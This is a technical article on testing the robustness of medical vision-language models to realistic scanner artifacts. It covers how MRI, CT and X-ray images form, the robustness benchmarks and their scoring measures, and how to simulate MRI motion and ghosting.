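# Testing medical vision-language models with realistic MRI, CT and X-ray artifacts

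## Acquisition artifacts and why generic noise is a poor substitute

Medical vision-language models take a medical image and text and produce text, such as an answer to a question about a scan or a draft of the radiologist's report. Some instead score how well an image and a sentence match. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most medical benchmarks use clean, curated images. Hospital scans are often worse because patients breathe and move, technicians keep the radiation dose low, and metal hip implants cause streaks in the image. A robustness test deliberately degrades images by known amounts and measures how much worse the model's output gets. The result depends heavily on which degradations the tester picks, and a sensible choice starts from how the scanner makes the image.

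### How MRI, CT and radiography form an image

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures radio signals from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water and fat. A strong magnet aligns the nuclei, a radio pulse knocks them out of alignment, and they give off a faint signal as they recover. Additional magnetic fields make the frequency and phase of that signal depend on position. The scanner records k-space, a grid of numbers in which each entry gives the strength and phase of one wave pattern across the slice. A Fourier transform adds up the waves to form the image. Filling the grid line by line can take minutes, and a patient who moves partway through makes the lines inconsistent with each other. *Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) traces most MRI faults to this long scanning time and to hardware limits. Motion produces ghosts, which are displaced copies of the anatomy. Radio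 interference produces regular bands, and a field of view too small for the body part folds the anatomy over onto itself. Unevenness in the scanner's hardware produces bias fields, which are gradual changes in brightness across the image.

Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the body from many angles as the tube circles the patient. Each detector reading measures how much of the beam the tissue along one line absorbed. A reconstruction algorithm computes a cross-sectional slice from the full set of readings, called the sinogram, and every pixel in that slice depends on readings from every angle. Xu and colleagues attribute two common faults to attempts to save radiation and time. A low dose leaves random grain, and too few angles leave regular stripes. Metal causes a third fault by blocking nearly all of the beam along some lines, and the reconstruction turns those bad readings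 into bright and dark streaks that radiate from the implant.

Radiography, or ordinary X-ray imaging, needs no reconstruction, so faults appear directly in the image. One brief exposure projects the body onto a flat detector, superimposing everything along the beam's path. Too little exposure makes the image grainy, movement blurs the edges, and if the patient is turned relative to the detector, the heart and lungs appear to have a different shape.

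### What a vision-language model does with a scan

In the usual test, the model receives the finished image but not the raw data behind it. An image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, in most current designs one list for each small patch. A connecting layer maps those numbers into the space in which the language model represents text, as *Medical-Checklist* (2026) describes. The language model then writes its output from the mapped numbers and the prompt. None of these steps marks a region of the image as unreliable. If a ghost changes a patch's numbers the way a lesion would, the language model can use only the rest of the image, the wording of the prompt and what it learned in training to tell the two apart.

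In medical visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, either in free text or by choosing from fixed options. With fixed options, it can be right by luck. Questions also differ greatly in how much image quality they need. "Which organ is this?" can be answered from a heavily degraded image, while the answer to a question about a small nodule may depend on a few dozen pixels.

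In report generation, a model writes the findings of an examination from its images, without a question to direct it to the relevant spot. It has to decide which findings to mention, where they are, how large they are, and which diseases to rule out. A degraded image can cause the model to report a finding that isn't there or omit a real one, and a question about another part of the scan would not reveal the omission.

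### Two kinds of degradation

An acquisition artifact is an image fault that arises while a scan is being taken or reconstructed. A generic corruption, such as Gaussian noise, blur or pixelation, is a degradation that a tester can apply to any image, however it was produced. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between general and modality-specific corruptions, and they argue that the corruptions common in tests on ordinary photographs do not capture faults such as MRI motion.

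To add Gaussian noise to a brain MRI, a tester draws a separate random number for each pixel and adds it to that pixel's brightness. Because these numbers are independent, the errors largely cancel when averaged over neighboring pixels. Over a block of 4 by 4 pixels, the noise in the average is a quarter of the noise in a single pixel. If the patient moves during the scan, the motion corrupts some lines of k-space, but each entry in those lines represents a wave across the entire slice, so the damage reaches every part of the image. The damage also has a structure, and repeated movement such as breathing produces copies of the head at regular spacing. Averaging does little to remove a copy of the skull, because the errors along its edge are all in the same direction.

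Such a copy can look like disease. In *ROOD-MRI*, Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022) trained networks on clean brain scans to outline the hippocampi, the fluid-filled ventricles, and white matter hyperintensities, which are bright patches that doctors associate with aging and cognitive decline. They then tested the networks on degraded scans. In scans with ghosting, the copied skull sometimes appeared as a bright curve beside the ventricles, where hyperintensities often lie, and the network outlined it as one. This happened most when the image had only two ghosts and the copied skulls lined up with real hyperintensities.

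Noise made the same network miss disease, whereas the ghosts had imitated it. As the noise level rose from 0.16 to 0.32 of the image's own scale, the average overlap between the network's outline and the correct one fell by at least half for all three structures. In Boone and colleagues' example slice, the network found no lesions at noise levels of 0.32 and above, though a trained human reader could still outline them at 0.80.

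The average losses also differ in pattern. The table gives the fall in Dice score, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, averaged over five strengths with milder ones weighted more heavily.

| Degradation (Boone and colleagues) | Hippocampi | Ventricles | White matter lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI noise | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smoothing | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ghosting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Random motion | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
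| Bias field | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The ventricles are the most fragile of the three under noise, but under ghosting they lose less than a third of what the lesions lose. Testing with noise alone would therefore give a misleading picture of which is most fragile. No single noise level reproduces both rows, because noise and ghosting damage different things.

The contrast has limits. Smoothing, a highly generic corruption, also produced false lesions in these experiments, because the network misclassified the patient's actual skull as lesions. Noise can also be a real acquisition artifact. MRI receivers pick up random noise throughout k-space, which appears in the image as nearly independent pixel noise. Boone and colleagues used Rician noise, the form Gaussian noise takes when the scanner keeps only the signal's magnitude and discards its phase. Plain Gaussian noise approximates this well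 where the signal is strong, but it is a poor substitute for motion or metal artifacts.

These were also segmentation networks, which label pixels and produce no text. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two ways an artifact can cause errors in vision-language models. It can create a pattern that resembles pathology, or it can obscure a real abnormality. The paper gives an example of each. Models that had correctly judged one scan normal judged it diseased after the researchers added random motion, and models that had detected the disease in another scan missed it after random noise was added. Because these two cases were hand-picked, they show that both errors happen but give little indication of how often.

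A test with generic noise may overstate the danger of real artifacts as easily as understate it. Cui and colleagues found that nine of the fifteen most damaging perturbations for segmentation were specific to medical imaging, but in their question-answering test ordinary blur did the most harm. Nobody can tell from a generic test's score which error it makes, because there is no way to match "Gaussian noise, level 3" to the artifact caused by a patient's cough.

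### From ImageNet-C to medical images

The format of these tests comes from computer vision. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for object recognition. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. The corrupted images were intended only for testing, not for training.

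Hendrycks and Dietterich set this apart from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change that an attacker could craft against one particular model. Corruption robustness is an average. Draw a corruption c from the set C of those that occur in practice, apply it to an image x with the correct label y, and ask how often the model f still gets it right:

corruption robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

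The Corruption Error adds up a model's error rates over the five severities of one corruption and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. The division keeps a hard corruption such as fog from outweighing an easy one. A second version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, and the two versions can lead to different conclusions. ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%) and fewer on corrupted ones as well, but its errors did not grow any more slowly under corruption.

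The definition also explains why radiology cannot borrow the list unchanged. C is meant to approximate what happens to images in the real world, and Hendrycks and Dietterich chose their corruptions for photographs, including some, such as snow, that do not occur in CT. A medical test can keep the arithmetic and the five severities, but it has to replace C, which takes knowledge of each scanner. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) observes that medical imaging took up such testing more slowly, and the need to replace C may be part of the reason. Another obstacle is that researchers often remove scans with mild artifacts from their training and validation sets, as Boone and colleagues note, so the problem first appears when someone has to analyze a scan that cannot be repeated.

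Boone and colleagues made the replacement for MRI in *ROOD-MRI*, whose journal version appeared in *NeuroImage* in 2023. They kept the five severities and chose 11 transformations. Ghosting, random motion, bias fields and Rician noise are acquisition artifacts in the strict sense. The others cover shifts in contrast, lower resolution, smoothing, and changes in the position or shape of the head. They dropped the reference network, so a model can be scored by itself, and gave each severity two thirds of the weight of the one below it because they reasoned that extreme faults are rarer in practice. The tests covered only brain segmentation. Training on degraded scans made the networks considerably more robust when segmenting normal anatomy, but they remained fragile on white matter lesions.

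*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) covers 12 datasets and nine kinds of imaging, from pathology slides to retinal photographs, again with corruptions at five severities. The task was to classify each image. Averaged over all 12 datasets, the balanced accuracy of ResNet-50, which counts every class equally, fell from 75.4% to 56.2%. ViT-B/16, a transformer from the family that many image encoders belong to, fell only from 78.9% to 72.0%.

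Some MedMNIST-C corruptions closely match the instrument, such as air bubbles on a pathology slide or the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves around a picture of skin. Its scanner corruptions are much less specific. The benchmark contains no MRI dataset, and it uses the same list of corruptions for chest radiographs and abdominal CT slices, even though a radiograph is a single projection and a CT slice is reconstructed from many. The list consists of four kinds of pixel noise, Gaussian blur, JPEG compression, pixelation, and changes of brightness, contrast and gamma (a curve that lightens or darkens the midtones). These all alter the finished image rather than the sinogram, so the CT images never show metal streaks or the stripes caused by scanning from too few angles. Di Salvo and colleagues present their corruptions as simulations of real-world artifacts, which is a generous description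 of the CT ones.

None of these three benchmarks includes questions for a model to answer. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) extended this testing to vision-language models with MediMeta-C, but the task was still classification and the corruptions were generic. The benchmarks in which models answer questions about degraded scans date from 2025 and 2026. They are the artifact benchmark of Cheng and colleagues, RobustMed-Bench (Xu and colleagues), MedQ-Deg (Liu and colleagues), MedFM-Robust (Cui and colleagues) and the benchmark in *Med-R2* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The last is a borderline case because its noise and motion appear mainly in questions about image quality.

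## Choosing the images and questions and scoring the change

Testers use a paired design so that the artifact is the only thing that changes between runs. They record the model's answer to a question about a clean image, add the artifact to that image, and ask again with the same wording, answer options, option order, and model settings. Because both runs use the same questions, a difference in scores can't come from one run having harder questions.

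The software that adds an artifact often changes the image in other ways too, such as resizing it, rescaling its brightness or saving it as a JPEG. If the clean image skips those steps, the measured drop in score will include their effect, so the clean image should go through the same software with the artifact's strength set to zero. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question about the same clean image differently each time. Running the clean set twice shows how many answers change because of this randomness alone.

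### Simulated faults and real changes in the data

Testers who want a clean and a corrupted version of the same image usually have to simulate the artifact, since hospitals rarely scan a patient twice, once moving and once still. In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) warn against relying on simulation alone. Their framework for testing medical question answering requires realistic changes in the data, scoring that captures what an answer means and not just its wording, and simple baselines that show how well a model does without the image.

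To support the first requirement, they fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, an open medical vision-language model, on the SLAKE question set and then changed the test data in several ways. When they added blur, noise or brightness changes to the images, the model kept up to 96% of its accuracy on fixed-option questions. It kept 75% when they trained it on CT and MRI and tested it on X-rays, and 61% when they asked about organ size, a question type they had left out of the training data.

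This is good evidence that generic corruptions miss some of the ways a model can fail. It is weaker evidence against simulating artifacts, because asking a new type of question does not test an image fault, and the organ-size test had only 56 questions. The experiment also did not compare simulated motion with real motion.

Real shifts also lack paired images. In another experiment, Kahl and colleagues fine-tuned the model on chest radiographs of patients over 60. With one fine-tuning method, it then answered 58% of fixed-option questions correctly for other patients over 60 and 74% for patients under 40. It would be surprising if the model were really better with an age group missing from its fine-tuning data. The younger patients' questions may have been easier, but we can't tell from the scores because the two groups share no images. Kahl and colleagues are also wary of the result because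 their models did poorly on this dataset throughout.

### What the public collections store

Most medical tests take their images from a handful of public collections.

| Collection | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | Single CT and MRI slices, and X-rays | Fixed-option and free-text questions |
| VQA-RAD | Single CT and MRI slices, and chest X-rays, from an online teaching archive | Fixed-option and free-text questions written by clinicians |
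| OmniMedVQA | Two-dimensional images from dozens of older public datasets | Multiple-choice questions |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, as hospital-format (DICOM) files and as JPEGs | Radiologists' reports; a separate project, MIMIC-CXR-VQA, adds questions |

None of them includes k-space or sinograms. Apart from the DICOM files, they mostly hold 8-bit pictures, which have 256 shades of gray. This format loses important information from CT scans, which measure density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1000, water is 0 and dense bone can exceed 1000. To make a picture of soft tissue, software might spread the 256 shades over the range from −160 to 240 and turn everything below it black and everything above it white. Lung tissue, at around −800, becomes the same black as the air outside the body, and bone becomes the same white as a steel screw. A realistic low-dose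 simulation has to calculate how much of the X-ray beam the body absorbed, and with these pictures that calculation would have to rely on guesses about the lost densities.

MRI has no fixed brightness scale to lose, but the usual image file leaves out the phase of the signal. A Fourier transform of the image produces something that looks like k-space but isn't the data the scanner recorded. Single-slice files also make motion harder to simulate realistically in both CT and MRI. When a patient nods, tissue from the neighboring slice moves into view, and a single-slice file doesn't contain that tissue.

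The DICOM version of MIMIC-CXR keeps more of the original image information than the JPEG version, although X-ray machines have usually processed its pixel values already. The makers of the JPEG version also evened out the contrast of each image, so its gray levels no longer reliably reflect exposure.

When the full CT volume or the raw MRI data is available, it is best to add the artifact there and then export the versions with and without it as the 8-bit pictures the model expects. For OmniMedVQA, this sometimes requires going back to the older dataset an image came from. Testers who have only the picture can still run a useful comparison, but they should describe the artifact as an approximation. They should also check the "clean" images first, because some will already contain motion or noise.

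### Questions that need the image

Models can answer many medical questions without seeing the scan. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and one from JAMA. Most of these questions include a short description of the patient. The table shows the accuracy of four of the six models they tested.

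| Model | NEJM with image | NEJM without | JAMA with image | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

Removing the image lowered GPT-5's score on JAMA by less than 4 points. An artifact test on the same questions would therefore be unlikely to find a drop of 10 points, however bad the artifact, unless the artifact misled the model. A ghost that looks like a lesion, for example, might make the model do worse than it would with no image. Without such an artifact, a tester would report excellent robustness, mostly because the score on these questions depends little on the image.

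If half the questions in a set depend on the image and an artifact lowers the model's score by 20 points on that half, the score over the whole set drops by 10 points. The same model and artifact can therefore produce different drops on two benchmarks with different shares of such questions. A tester can make the results easier to compare by dividing the drop under the artifact by the drop from the clean-image score to the text-only score. This ratio is the share of the image's benefit that the artifact destroyed.

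Choosing questions by hand helps, but models can still answer some of them without the image. Gu and colleagues picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image, many as bare as "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would get 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell to exactly 20%. So something in the original set of options had helped it choose the right answer. The model may have seen the questions during training, or it may have learned patterns in how exam writers choose wrong answers.

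A harsher check is to replace the image with one that makes a previously wrong option correct. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 NEJM questions, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which suggests that its answers were not always based on the image. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, and 40 questions is a small sample.

These models weren't fine-tuned on the questions. Fine-tuned models can exploit patterns in a dataset even more directly, so Kahl and colleagues recommend two baselines. One is the same model trained and tested without images. The other uses no model and gives the most frequent answer to each question in the training set. The table shows their results on fixed-option questions, with LLaVA-Med and the same fine-tuning method throughout.

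| Dataset | With images | Without images | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 85% | 55% | 69% |
| OVQA (orthopedic scans) | 84% | 74% | 75% |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | 61% | 55% | Too few repeated questions |

On this evidence, SLAKE is the best of the three for an artifact test because its images add the most. On OVQA, the images add only about 10 points that an artifact could remove. The 61% on MIMIC-CXR-VQA is less reliable than it looks, because it had a standard deviation of 15 points across training runs. SLAKE also shows why a tester needs both baselines. The lookup beat the model without images by 14 points, so a tester who ran only that model would have thought the questions were harder to guess than they are.

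Another approach is to keep only questions whose answers change when the image is degraded. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* to build Bench-C, a test that uses everyday images, charts and text and has no medical focus. They ran three small models on 4,000 multiple-choice questions under 19 generic corruptions at five severities. They kept the 1,750 questions on which all three models' answers varied with severity under at least one corruption. They then scored these questions on how much the answers varied and how different the questions were from one another, and kept the 849 that scored above average.

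More than half of the original questions thus did not get a varying answer from at least one of the models. Some were too easy for any corruption to matter, and the model got others wrong every time. Keeping these questions would have made every model look steadier.

Because of this filtering, the drops on Bench-C overstate what would happen on an ordinary set of questions, as Sui and colleagues make clear. A medical tester who filters this way should also report the drop on the full set. The models that select the questions should be different from the models under test, as they were in Bench-C. Otherwise the tester picks questions that a model happened to get wrong under an artifact and then counts those same errors as evidence of fragility.

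Easy questions about which organ or type of scan an image shows also make the average drop in score smaller. Xu and colleagues suspect this is partly why movement in X-rays lowered some of their models' scores so little. Testers can report scores on these questions separately from scores on questions about lesions.

### Training data and prompts

Every collection in the table of image sources has been public for years, so a model may have trained on the test questions. For example, Lingshu, an open medical model in RobustMed-Bench, is known to have trained on SLAKE. On clean MRI images, its free-text answers scored 86 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, while the other three models scored between 39 and 46. Part of the gap may be because Lingshu learned SLAKE's short style of answer, since long answers lose points on this measure even when they are right.

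Contamination can make the drop too small or too large. A model that has memorized which answer goes with a question's wording will look robust because it will keep giving that answer however bad the image becomes. If it has memorized the answer for a particular picture, an artifact may stop it from recognizing the picture, and the drop will be larger than it would be on a new patient's scan. The paired design removes neither effect. The safest material is a set of recent scans that the hospital has never released. If no such scans are available, the tester can check each model's published list of training data and report the contaminated models separately.

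The prompt should also stay the same between the clean and degraded runs. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options of their 175 questions and changed nothing else, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, or about eight more correct answers. They attribute the rise to chance or to less interference from the wrong options. Many artifact tests report drops of about that size, so changing the option order between runs could hide a real drop or create a false one. Repeating the whole comparison with two or three other orders and wordings shows whether the drop depends on one particular prompt.

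Some prompts also change what the test measures. "Answer only with the letter" stops a model from reporting that the scan is unreadable, while "This image may contain artifacts" gives it a warning it wouldn't normally get in a hospital. Both are legitimate tests, but their results shouldn't be averaged together.

### Measuring the drop

The basic measure is the drop, which is the clean baseline minus the score under the artifact, in percentage points. Dividing it by the clean baseline gives the relative drop:

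relative drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the artifact) / clean accuracy

Some papers report the relative robustness instead, which is 1 minus this number. Neither version allows for guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, so only its accuracy above 25% is there to lose. If c is the accuracy of random guessing, the corrected version is:

chance-corrected drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the artifact) / (clean accuracy − c)

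The choice of measure can change which model looks most fragile. The table shows all three measures, calculated from Sui and colleagues' averages for three models on Bench-C. The last column assumes, as a simplification, that every question had four options.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 11.5 | 17% | 28% |
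| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1% | 4.0 | 9% | 21% |
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2% | 4.1 | 12% | 40% |

Qwen2.5-VL had the largest drop in accuracy of the 13 models in the study, but it also had the most accuracy to lose. Emu3-Chat lost far fewer points, but they made up a much larger share of its small margin above chance. A report should give the clean baseline and the drop in points so that readers can calculate the share lost. Dividing the drop by the baseline's margin above chance gives an unstable figure when that margin is close to zero.

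### Counting answer flips

An artifact makes some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. The drop in accuracy is the first number minus the second, divided by the number of questions. Across all models and corruptions in Bench-C, 12.0% of answers went from correct to wrong and 4.8% went from wrong to correct. Accuracy therefore fell by an average of 7.2 points, although almost 17% of answers changed between correct and wrong.

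Corrupting an image adds no useful information, so most of the gains are probably luck. When corruption hides the detail a model relied on, the model will switch to another option, which is occasionally the right one. Sui and colleagues likewise interpret the gains as a sign of instability. A model can also switch from one wrong option to another, which affects neither the drop nor the number of flips. Falcon2-VLM had the smallest drop of the 13 models in the study, yet it changed its chosen option in 26% of the cases and ranked second to last in how often it kept its answer.

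Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. On Gu and colleagues' 175 questions, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it often declined to answer and each refusal was scored as an error. GPT-5 guessed and scored 37.7%. A refusal serves a doctor better than a guess when the image is missing or motion has made it unreadable. Excluding refusals from the score would also be misleading, because a model could then look robust by refusing every difficult image. For each run, the tester should report the number of correct answers, wrong answers, refusals, and answers that the scoring program could not match to any option. An artifact can increase the last number simply because the model starts to describe the poor image before it answers.

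Free-text answers are harder to score. Older measures, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count the words an answer shares with a reference. If the reference is "fracture of the left femur" and the model writes "fracture of the right femur," four of the five words match, and the answer scores 80% even though it names the wrong leg. An artifact that causes such a mistake would barely affect the score.

Kahl and colleagues use Gemma, an open language model from Google, as the judge. It compares each answer with the reference, given the question, and awards one to five stars. An exact match gets five stars automatically. To check the judge, they had five people rate 100 answers from each of three datasets, none of which exactly matched the reference. On SLAKE and OVQA, Gemma agreed with the people more closely than the best word-matching measure did. Its rank correlation with their ratings was higher by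 0.15 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, where the answers are lists of standard terms, word matching did slightly better. Language models specialized in medicine were among the worst judges, so a tester can't assume that a medical model is the right choice.

For an artifact test, the judge should not be told which answers came from degraded images. The tester also has to decide in advance how many stars count as correct, because flips between correct and incorrect can't be counted without a cutoff. An inconsistent judge will cause some flips, and the second run on clean images gives an idea of how many.

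### A worked example

In RobustMed-Bench, the model InternVL-3-9B answered 77.05% of the fixed-option MRI questions correctly on clean images and 71.31% after Xu and colleagues added simulated patient motion. This is a drop of 5.74 percentage points, or 7.4% of the clean-image accuracy. If every question had two equally likely options, guessing would score 50%, and the drop would be 21% of the model's clean-image accuracy above chance.

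Whether this could be chance depends on the number of questions. Xu and colleagues give the total for MRI, 343, but not the number with fixed options. The percentages suggest 122, since 94 out of 122 is 77.05% and 87 out of 122 is 71.31%. The same reasoning gives 280 fixed-option questions for CT and 140 for X-ray. The three figures add up to 542 of the benchmark's 1,500 questions, or 36%, which matches the share that Xu and colleagues state and supports the inferred figure of 122.

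So the model got seven fewer questions right. The standard test for paired results is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that flipped between right and wrong. If motion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, in that case, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

| Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Net loss | Exact p-value |
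|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 0.14 |

All three rows have the same two accuracies. In the first row, the model lost seven answers and gained none, which would happen by chance in 2 out of 128 cases. Most researchers would accept that motion did harm there. In the last row, a split this uneven would occur about one time in seven even if motion had no effect. Two gains are enough to raise the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

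The published accuracies aren't enough to tell which row is true. In Bench-C, answers went from correct to wrong about 2.5 times as often as from wrong to correct, which is close to the ratio of 12 to 5. Bench-C used different images and generic corruptions, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the row with no gains is optimistic.

Even the right row would probably overstate the evidence. McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, but SLAKE has many questions about each image, so one badly degraded scan could flip several answers at once. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole images, or whole patients where the dataset identifies them, and recalculating the drop each time.

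None of this can be done with two percentages alone. Benchmarks should publish the number of flips in each direction next to every drop, and preferably the model's answer to each question with an image identifier. The tester already has this data once both runs are finished.

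## Simulating motion, ghosting and bias fields in MRI

Most simulators degrade a clean MRI image by taking its Fourier transform to approximate its k-space, changing the values there as the fault would have, and transforming the result back into an image. Bias fields are the main exception, because a simulator can multiply the image by the field directly.

### How the scanner fills k-space

A slice of 256 by 256 pixels has a k-space grid of the same size. Each entry is a complex number whose phase sets where the crests of its wave fall. Entries near the center describe broad waves, which set the overall brightness and large shapes. Entries near the edge describe fine waves, which sharpen boundaries. The central entry is the sum of all pixel values.

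The scanner records one line of this grid in a few milliseconds, then waits before recording the next. At one line every half second, 256 lines take just over two minutes. Radiologists call the direction along a line the frequency-encoding direction, and the direction from one line to the next the phase-encoding direction. A patient hardly moves while the scanner records a single line but can easily move between lines, so motion artifacts spread mainly along the phase-encoding direction, whichever way the patient moved.

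*TorchIO* (Pérez-García, Sparks and Ourselin, 2021) describes a free Python library of the same name that simulates several MRI artifacts. The library was built to add variety to the training images of neural networks, but it is also used for testing. For example, Liu and colleagues used TorchIO and three other tools to make the degradations in MedQ-Deg.

### Patient motion

If a patient turns their head after line 100, the first 100 lines record the head in one pose and the remaining 156 record it in another. No single image fits both sets, so the inverse transform produces an image with blurred edges, ripples beside sharp boundaries and sometimes faint displaced copies of the anatomy.

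A simulator reproduces this in four steps:

1. Choose the phase-encoding direction, the lines at which the patient moves, and the size of each movement.
2. Compute the k-space of the head in each pose.
3. Build a new grid, taking each line from the pose the patient was in when the scanner would have recorded it.
4. Apply the inverse Fourier transform and keep the magnitude of each pixel.

When the patient only shifts and does not turn, step 2 needs no new image. Shifting an image by dx and dy pixels leaves the strength of every wave unchanged and moves only its crests. If S is the original k-space of an image with Nx by Ny pixels, the k-space after the shift is:

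S_moved(kx, ky) = S(kx, ky) × exp( −2πi (kx·dx/Nx + ky·dy/Ny) )

The exponential is a phase ramp, meaning the change in phase grows steadily with distance from the center. For a shift of 5 pixels along the phase-encoding direction in a 256-line scan, the phase change is zero at the center and grows by about 7 degrees with each line, so the wave is inverted about 26 lines out.

Rotation is harder to simulate because turning the image by 10 degrees also turns its k-space by 10 degrees, so the lines the scanner records no longer fall on the points of the original grid. Estimating values between those points is error-prone because k-space changes abruptly from one entry to the next. Simulators therefore usually rotate the image, where neighboring pixels are more alike, and then take its Fourier transform. TorchIO handles all movement this way. It splits k-space into segments along a randomly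 chosen axis, moves the image rigidly for each segment, and fills the segment's lines from the moved image's Fourier transform.

#### Why the center matters most

Most of the signal is near the center of k-space. In a crude one-dimensional model of a head, a uniform bar 180 pixels wide in a field of 256, the five central k-space entries hold more than 95% of the signal energy. Movement does the most damage when it makes the lines in this region inconsistent with one another.

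Suppose the bar shifts by 5 pixels, and the scanner records the lines in order from one edge of k-space to the other. If the shift comes after 80% of the lines, it affects only the weak outer lines on one side. The squared error, measured before the simulator takes the magnitude, is then about 2% of what it would be if every line were recorded after the shift. If the shift comes halfway through, the error is about 50% of that value, because each pose supplies half of the strong lines.

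Movement early in a scan degrades the image about as little as movement late in it. If the patient moves after 20% of the lines have been acquired, nearly all the signal comes from the new pose, so the image is fairly sharp but shows a shifted head. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with the clean image would wrongly count the whole shift as damage.

TorchIO simulates two movements by default, which divides k-space into three segments, and the middle one normally contains the center. If a moved pose fills that segment, the output mainly shows a turned or displaced head. The model's answers may then change because of the new position rather than the artifact. The tester can avoid this by making sure that the original pose fills the center.

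The effect of a movement also depends on the order in which the scanner records the lines. Many clinical scans record several lines after each radio pulse, and some record the center first. In a center-first scan, movement in the opening seconds degrades the image most, while movement halfway through may have little effect. A simulator that assigns each pose a block of neighboring lines imitates the simple edge-to-edge order.

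Rotating the image also blurs it slightly, because the software must estimate brightness between pixels. TorchIO does this by linear interpolation, which averages neighboring pixels and weakens the finest detail. Some of the measured drop in performance may come from this blur. A tester can measure the blur's effect by rotating an image a few degrees and back, without combining poses, and running the model on the result.

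### Ghosting

Ghosts appear when the movement is regular. TorchIO lists breathing, the heartbeat, and pulsing blood and cerebrospinal fluid as the most important causes in patients. If a patient breathes once every four seconds and the scanner records a line every half second, the disturbance repeats every eight lines. In a 256-line image, this produces copies of the moving anatomy spaced 256/8 = 32 pixels apart along the phase-encoding direction.

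The usual simulation weakens every second, third or nth line of k-space. As an example, take 256 lines numbered from −128 to 127, with line 0 at the center, and multiply every odd-numbered line by 0.8. The multiplier for line k is then:

w(k) = 0.9 + 0.1 × (−1)^k

This equals 1 on even lines and 0.8 on odd ones. The Fourier transform treats the two terms separately. The 0.9 gives back the original image at 90% of its brightness. The other term reverses the sign of every second line, which is exactly the phase ramp for a shift of 128 pixels, since exp(−2πi·k·128/256) = (−1)^k. The result is:

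new image(y) = 0.9 × image(y) + 0.1 × image(y − 128)

The copy wraps around at the edge of the picture. If the head occupies rows 38 to 218, its copied edges land on rows 166 and 90, both inside the real head. The copy of scalp fat with a brightness of 200 adds 20 to the tissue underneath. Brain tissue that started at 100 falls to 90, and the copied scalp then raises it to 110. A model could mistake this curved bright strip for a lesion, as the segmentation networks of Boone and colleagues did with copied skulls.

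If the tester instead weakens the even lines, which include the center, the copy changes sign. The same strip of brain falls to 70, so the ghost is dark inside the head. It still looks bright over the black background because the last step keeps only the magnitude. Two programs can therefore weaken the same number of lines by the same factor and produce opposite patterns inside the brain.

#### Ghost strength in different tools

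Multiplying every Rth line by a factor a leaves the main image with a weight of 1 − (1 − a)/R and creates R − 1 copies, each with a strength of (1 − a)/R. The table applies these formulas to the example above and to the settings in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026), which tested five medical image encoders on artificially degraded brain scans. It also covers the default range in TorchIO's *Augmentation* documentation, assuming that an intensity of 1 removes a line and 0.5 halves it.

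| Setting | Main image | Copies | Strength of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2nd line × 0.8 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Every 3rd line × 0.70 (Mielcarz and colleagues, mildest) | 0.90 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Every 3rd line × 0.45 (Mielcarz and colleagues, strongest) | 0.82 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Every 4th line removed (TorchIO, 4 ghosts, intensity 1) | 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Every 10th line × 0.5 (TorchIO, 10 ghosts, intensity 0.5) | 0.95 | 9 | 0.05 |

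Within TorchIO's default range, the ghost copies in one image can be five times as strong as those in another, so an image with more ghosts isn't necessarily worse.

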